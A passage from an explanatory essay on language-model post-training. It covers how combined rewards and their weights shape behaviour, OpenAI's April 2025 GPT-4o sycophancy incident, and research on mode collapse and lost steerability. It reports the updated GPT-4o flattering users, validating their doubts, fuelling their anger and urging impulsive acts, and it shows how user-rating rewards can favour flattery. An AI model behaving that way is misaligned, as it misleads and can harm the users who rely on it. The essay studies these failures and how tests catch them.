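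loss = Σ wᵢ × KL( π ‖ πᵢ )

where πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ its weight. The student samples its own responses, and the specialists supply their probabilities for every possible next token. This gives the student far more information than one score per response, and nobody has to put a mathematics check and a rubric score on the same scale.

Someone still has to set priorities when merging specialists, by choosing the weights and deciding which specialist matters for which prompt. A question from a frightened patient needs both medical accuracy and tact, and the specialists may favor different next sentences. The student also learns any bad behavior that a specialist learned from its own reward. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy also serves as the grader, which again creates the risk that a model will overlook its own mistakes.

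DeepSeek's researchers report that merging avoids the loss of performance that mixed training often causes. Olmo's mixed run lost little benchmark performance compared with single-domain runs. The two reports don't contradict each other, because Olmo's run covered four domains in a much smaller model.

### Why scale and weight matter

The effect of a reward's weight depends on the range of the score it multiplies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A grader scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, for a total of 5 to 25, and for some prompts a program also returns 0 or 1. The researchers rescale the program's result to 0 or 25 before combining the two in a ratio of 9 to 1.

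If the ratio means weights of 0.9 and 0.1, passing the program's check adds 2.5 to the reward, almost three times the 0.9 added by one extra point from the grader. Without the stretching, passing would add only 0.1, about a ninth of what a grader's point adds, and the check would have almost no effect on training.

*AgentOmnia* (2026) converts every reward to 0 or 1 so that all rewards have the same range, but an excellent answer then gets the same reward as one that barely passes.

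A reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary within a group, because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose that in DeepRubric's formula all the reports in a group score between 0.70 and 0.74 on the rubric, while their citation scores run from 0 to 1. The rubric can change the total by at most 0.02, and the citations by up to 0.2. The citations therefore largely determine which report gets the highest total, even though the rubric has by far the larger weight.

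Suppose a developer adds user ratings to a main reward, and the model can answer a user's question candidly or with flattery. The scores in this example are made up.

| Answer | Main reward | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the user ratings have a weight of w, the candid answer gets 0.6 + 0.2w and the flattering one gets 0.5 + 0.6w. The flattering answer scores higher when 0.4w exceeds 0.1, meaning that user ratings have more than a quarter of the main reward's weight.

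A small change in w can produce a large change in the trained model's behaviour. Suppose the starting model flatters 20% of the time and β is 0.05. In the KL-penalised optimum, the model flatters 14% of the time at w = 0.2 and 65% at w = 0.5. The main reward is the same in both cases and still gives the candid answer the higher score.

Several small additions can have the same effect even if each is harmless alone. With w = 0.15, the ratings favour flattery by 0.06, which isn't enough to overcome the main reward's margin of 0.1 against it. Nor is a second new signal that favours flattery by 0.05. Together they favour it by 0.11, so the flattering answer gets the higher total reward. A developer who tests each change separately won't see the problem until the changes go into the same model.

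### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

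OpenAI normally tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses.

These ratings are attractive because they come from people with real questions, in enormous numbers and at almost no cost. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users often rate an answer before finding out whether the advice was good. They also rate answers to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be worst.

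Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had no test for it in its release process.

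The company relied on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions, mainly because users had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

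OpenAI's account of what it changed, tested and decided is first-hand, and there is little reason to doubt it. The company is less certain about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that each change may have contributed and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

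OpenAI could have tested this explanation by retraining the model without the thumbs reward, or with a smaller weight on it, and measuring sycophancy. Its account includes no such experiment. It also omits the reward weights, so nobody outside the company can check whether the primary signal lost influence because its weight fell or because the new signals outweighed it.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier the same week, emphasizes a different cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. It says the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, whereas the later post describes them as an additional signal that came with the update. Both can be true if OpenAI had used the ratings in some other way before, but neither post explains this.

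### What a test before release can catch

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two responses, and how much people use the model. Approval ratings go up whether training on approval makes a model more helpful or more flattering, so a useful check has to measure something the reward doesn't.

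Such checks already existed for sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had shown how to count the times a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A developer could also show a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. Such tests are good at detecting frequent habits that someone has thought to test for. A test of factual questions could still have missed that a model encouraged users' anger.

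Detecting rare failures takes large tests. If a model gives dangerous encouragement in one conversation out of 1,000, a test with 500 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example. About 3,000 conversations would reduce that chance to 5%. Harm that builds up over weeks, such as emotional dependence on the model, won't appear in a set of single prompts, however large.

Hands-on testing can reveal problems that nobody has thought to measure, but the impressions it produces are easy to overrule. While training the Instruct model, the Olmo 3 researchers limited how much longer the preferred chat responses could be than the rejected ones. This lowered benchmark scores, especially in mathematics. They accepted the lower scores because their informal "vibe tests" almost always favoured the shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, the model trained for shorter answers also did better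 on benchmarks. That was partly luck, and the testers' judgement would have been useful even if the scores had stayed lower.

OpenAI also promised to give such judgements more weight. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, let some users try certain updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

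OpenAI seems to have kept the last promise. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports better sycophancy results than GPT-4o's, and the test scenarios it released in 2026 cover the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The practice isn't universal, since the main results for Olmo 3 cover safety and chat quality but include no separate sycophancy score. A published score shows that a developer ran the test, but not that a bad result would have stopped the release.

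## How post-training narrows what the model says

Post-trained models tend to give less varied responses than their base models, an effect called mode collapse. Benchmarks usually score responses one at a time, so they don't show whether ten people who ask for a story get ten different stories or the same story with different names. Some narrowing is intended, because a base model's variety includes forum pages and wrong answers, but it is harder to determine how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

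### Measuring variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct versions, and six "RL-Zero" models, which the Allen Institute trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories.

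They measured variety in four ways. One counts distinct sequences of words. Another converts each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and averages the distance between pairs. A third checks whether responses contradict one another. The last, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different responses:

V = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of responses. Sixteen identical responses score 1, sixteen unrelated ones score 16, and eight copies each of two unrelated responses score 2.

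On average, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models, but variety in wording stayed the same or increased. When the Think model wrote stories, its word-variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only word variety would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

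### What the narrowing buys

On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model on 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every model solved 94–97%. The gain is therefore mainly in reliability. If the base model solves a problem in 5 of 16 attempts and the trained model solves it in 15, pass@16 counts both as successes, but a user who asks only once is three times as likely to get the right answer from the trained model. (With scores this close to 100%, GSM8K can't settle the dispute about whether training changes which problems a model can solve at all.)

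Narrower output reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. This majority vote raised the base model's score by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Much of that difference is unavoidable, because the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both scored about 49% on a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

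Karouzos and colleagues measured variety across all 16 responses and again across only the correct ones, to distinguish the loss of correct alternatives from the removal of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training reduces the first measure from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.22 to 0.10. The second fall, 0.12, is 60% of the first, 0.20. They would count that 60% as genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

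The genuine share was 83% on a test of precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding benchmark and less than 10% on another. So post-training removes both mistakes and good alternatives, in proportions that depend on the task.

This method can't be applied to stories, which have no correct answer. The Think and Instruct models each beat the base model in over 97% of story comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons. Comparing two stories at a time doesn't penalize a story for resembling the model's other stories, so this kind of evaluation measures the improvement but not the loss of variety.

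In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of published stories and compared the model's continuations with the real ones. In short stories from *The New Yorker*, a classifier labelled about 20% of human sentences as conflict and 29% as emotionally neutral. The base model was more melodramatic than the human writers, with 47% conflict and 13% neutral. After all the post-training stages, the model was much less melodramatic than they were, with 7.5% conflict and 45% neutral.

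The model moved furthest from *The New Yorker*'s stories, which were professionally edited, so it's hard to call this good editing. It also wrote in almost the same style whether the opening came from the magazine, a writing workshop or a self-publishing website. The results concern variety rather than quality, because Li and colleagues didn't ask readers which continuations they preferred.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

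The table shows how average variety in meaning changed at each stage of Olmo 3's training, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages and ended with similar variety, but they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. Two reasoning models wrote most of Think's SFT examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Think had little variety left by the time it reached DPO.

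The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT and also removed the written reasoning from the examples. The broader data therefore restored some variety to a model that had already narrowed, which suggests the loss is partly reversible.

The 93% for RL-Zero may understate how much variety reinforcement learning removes. These models scored only 50–61% on GSM8K, close to the base model, so training had changed their answers much less. The result also depended on the reward. Models kept 99% of their variety when a program checked whether they followed instructions, but 88% when it ran tests on their code.

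### Narrow examples

SFT teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, including how much they vary. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics.

Larger Qwen and Llama base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the trend reversed in the instruction-tuned versions. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit their fine-tuning data more closely and so reproduce more of its narrowness. In their own training runs, adding more SFT examples also reduced variety.

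If that is right, SFT on varied examples should produce varied responses. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that it does. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

If people split evenly between two answers to a survey question, two random people agree half the time, so C is 0.5. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time has a C of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The ratio of the model's C to the human C is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model varies too little, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

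The researchers asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large social surveys as members of various demographic groups. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on more than about 3,000 real answers, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and SFT moved all four towards the human level.

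They also prove that the gap in collision probability between the model q and the population p is limited by how well the model fits the population:

| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

A model that has learned a population's answers almost perfectly can't be much less varied than the population. But small datasets can make things worse. On one survey, the model that started closest to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.22 before falling.

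Springer and colleagues found that more SFT data reduces variety, while Skobelev and colleagues found that it brings variety to the right level. These results are consistent because the training data differed. In Skobelev's survey experiment, thousands of people answered the same questions. An ordinary SFT dataset usually has one polished response per prompt, often from one of a few models, so it contains very little of the variety people would show.

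### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters also contribute to the narrowing, because people systematically favour familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the evidence, raters tend to prefer responses that a base model rates as more probable, even when the responses are equally correct.

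The KL-penalised optimum shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reward is the response's real quality r plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π_ref(y | x). The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, so training cubes the starting model's probabilities and then rescales them. Three equally good openings for a story with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at 78%, 17% and 5%.

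Some preference for familiar text is reasonable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range, and very improbable text is often incoherent. Human raters' bias toward familiar text can't directly explain the 23 points that Olmo's Instruct model lost at DPO, because no human raters chose the response pairs used in that stage.

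However, GPT-4.1 judged some of the pairs, and model judges may share the bias because they tend to prefer text they find easy to predict. Post-training seems to contribute little to this preference. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, it makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes which text the model prefers as a judge.

### The objective itself

A reward with no bias towards familiar text can still narrow what the model says, because training magnifies small differences. In one case, it turned raters' 60/40 preference for a brief answer into a 98/2 split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward. If one answer earns 1.0 and another 0.9, giving the second any probability lowers the average. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it.

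To fix this, the paper divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes probabilities proportional to rewards. The two answers would then get 53% and 47%. But poor answers also get a share, and there are usually far more of them. A thousand answers with a reward of 0.01 would together get five times as much probability as the two good ones.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimal model gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. But that probability can be very small. At β = 0.05, if one response scores 0.5 below another, its probability relative to the other is divided by exp(10), or about 22,000, so few users would ever see it.

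When two responses earn exactly the same reward, the optimum keeps the original ratio of their probabilities, so the objective doesn't narrow the choice between them. In practice, the scores nearly always differ a little because of raters' tastes or a grader's noise.

Several of these causes can operate together, and how much each contributes probably differs from model to model. In Olmo's Think model, nearly all the loss of variety happened during SFT, but *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The evidence is strongest for narrow training examples, because Springer and colleagues changed the variety of the data directly and saw the variety of the model's output change with it.

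### Tasks that need unpredictable answers

Some requests call for a range of answers rather than a single best one. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 7. All four post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. Post-training seems to have magnified a bias the base model already had.

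Asking for ten numbers at once gave a more even spread, but only because the post-trained models avoided repeats, as people do when they try to be random. A random sequence of ten such numbers usually contains about three repeats, and has none only 0.15% of the time. The base model's sequences looked much like this, whereas the post-trained models most often produced no repeats.

Predictability is also a disadvantage in some games. West and Potts had the models hide in one of several places from an opponent that knew their probabilities and always searched the place they were most likely to choose. A perfectly random player would escape about 85% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5% of the time, and Meta's post-trained version escaped 31.0% of the time. The version with only SFT did best among the post-trained ones, at 53.1%.

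In a small poetry contest, human judges ranked five poems from each of three models on each of four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one, and judges' overall preferences followed pleasantness more than originality. Training on such preferences would favour pleasant poems, which is consistent with typicality bias. The contest covered only four topics, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

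When asked for a random number, a model may favour one number, but this is a minor problem in itself because a current assistant can get a random number by running a line of code. Code is less help when the model needs to vary its poems or its moves in a negotiation.

### A narrow default and a loss of steerability

A model that usually gives one kind of answer may still give another when asked. An assistant can reasonably suggest recipes with meat by default, provided it stops once the user says they are vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls it "default collapse" when a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, and "steerability loss" when the model becomes less able to adopt another on request. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) found an early hint of steerability loss in gpt-3.5-turbo, which didn't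 appear to adjust its stories to the author it was told to imitate.

To study the two effects separately, Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, making twelve runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training.

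During training, the researchers tested each model with neutral questions and with prompts that told it to answer according to one side's values. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides.

Under SFT, models came to choose the trained side by default on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high but declined as training continued, including on the questions about work and family. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested.

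The researchers then tested whether the models were unable to follow the instruction or were refusing to. They described one side's values and asked which of the two options expressed them. Performance on this task fell along with steerability, and the models recognised the right option but refused to answer as instructed on only a small minority of questions.

To test the link between recognition and steerability, Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the final Llama models, which scored near zero on both, on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, both measures rose above 90% on held-out questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The researchers caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may simply have transferred what they learned from one to the other.

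The near-zero recognition scores suggest that the models picked the trained option whatever the question was, even when asked only which option matched a description. If they had forgotten what the values mean and guessed independently, they would have got both sides of a question right about a quarter of the time. The quick recovery also fits this explanation, as does the finding that some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its option. Free-form steerability also declined eventually, so the problem isn't confined to multiple choice.

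The experiment shows that one-sided training can damage steerability. Developers train ordinary assistants on many kinds of data, including examples of following instructions, so we can't tell from this experiment how much steerability those assistants have lost.

### Restoring variety

The easiest remedies don't require retraining the model. Springer and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature lowered the quality of stories from SFT models and, past a certain point, stopped adding variety. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think models' written reasoning, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks without restoring variety. They conclude that no change at the sampling stage can solve the problem alone, although switching off reasoning was the only such change they tested.

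Verbalized sampling changes the request from one answer to several. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program then picks one according to those probabilities. A model asked for a single joke can give its most likely one every time, but a list of five has to include others. Springer and colleagues tested a similar method, asking for several different stories in one conversation. It increased variety, but post-trained models still had clearly less than base models.

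Their own remedy was to label passages of the pretraining text with tags for features such as topic, place and characters, so that the model learned to write tags before text. SFT then taught the model to write responses that fit given tags, but barely changed how it chose tags. When a user asks for a story, the model first picks tags from the wide range it learned in pretraining. One such story was set in Baghdad, while the ordinary SFT model wrote about a girl in a tiny cottage.

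For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the SFT model and the base model, with almost no change in average benchmark scores. Adding tags only at the SFT stage helped much less, so a developer can't easily apply the method to an existing model. The researchers haven't tested it on large models.

Broader SFT data is easier to arrange, and Karouzos and colleagues recommend using examples from more than one or two models. The gain may be modest, though, because in their results Instruct had the broader data and still finished with slightly less variety than Think.

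A developer can also put the desired mix of perspectives into the objective. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty with weight λ for the distance between p, the shares of the model's responses that express each perspective, and a target q:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

(This uses β as elsewhere here; the paper writes the inverse of both weights.) They prove that the best policy keeps the RLHF-optimal choice of responses within each perspective and changes only how often each perspective appears. Its share is proportional to

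(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a, where a = λ / (λ + β)

Suppose ordinary RLHF gives one perspective 98% of the responses and the target is an even split. The shares become 87.5% and 12.5% when λ equals β, and about 60% and 40% when λ is nine times β.

One model grader identifies the prompts that involve the disagreement, and another rates where each response stands. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved a model closer to its target on one pair of values, while ordinary rewards pushed it to one side on another pair. The researchers haven't yet tested whether it preserves steerability. The method matches the target across all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet an even split by taking one side on every question about work and the other on every question about family.
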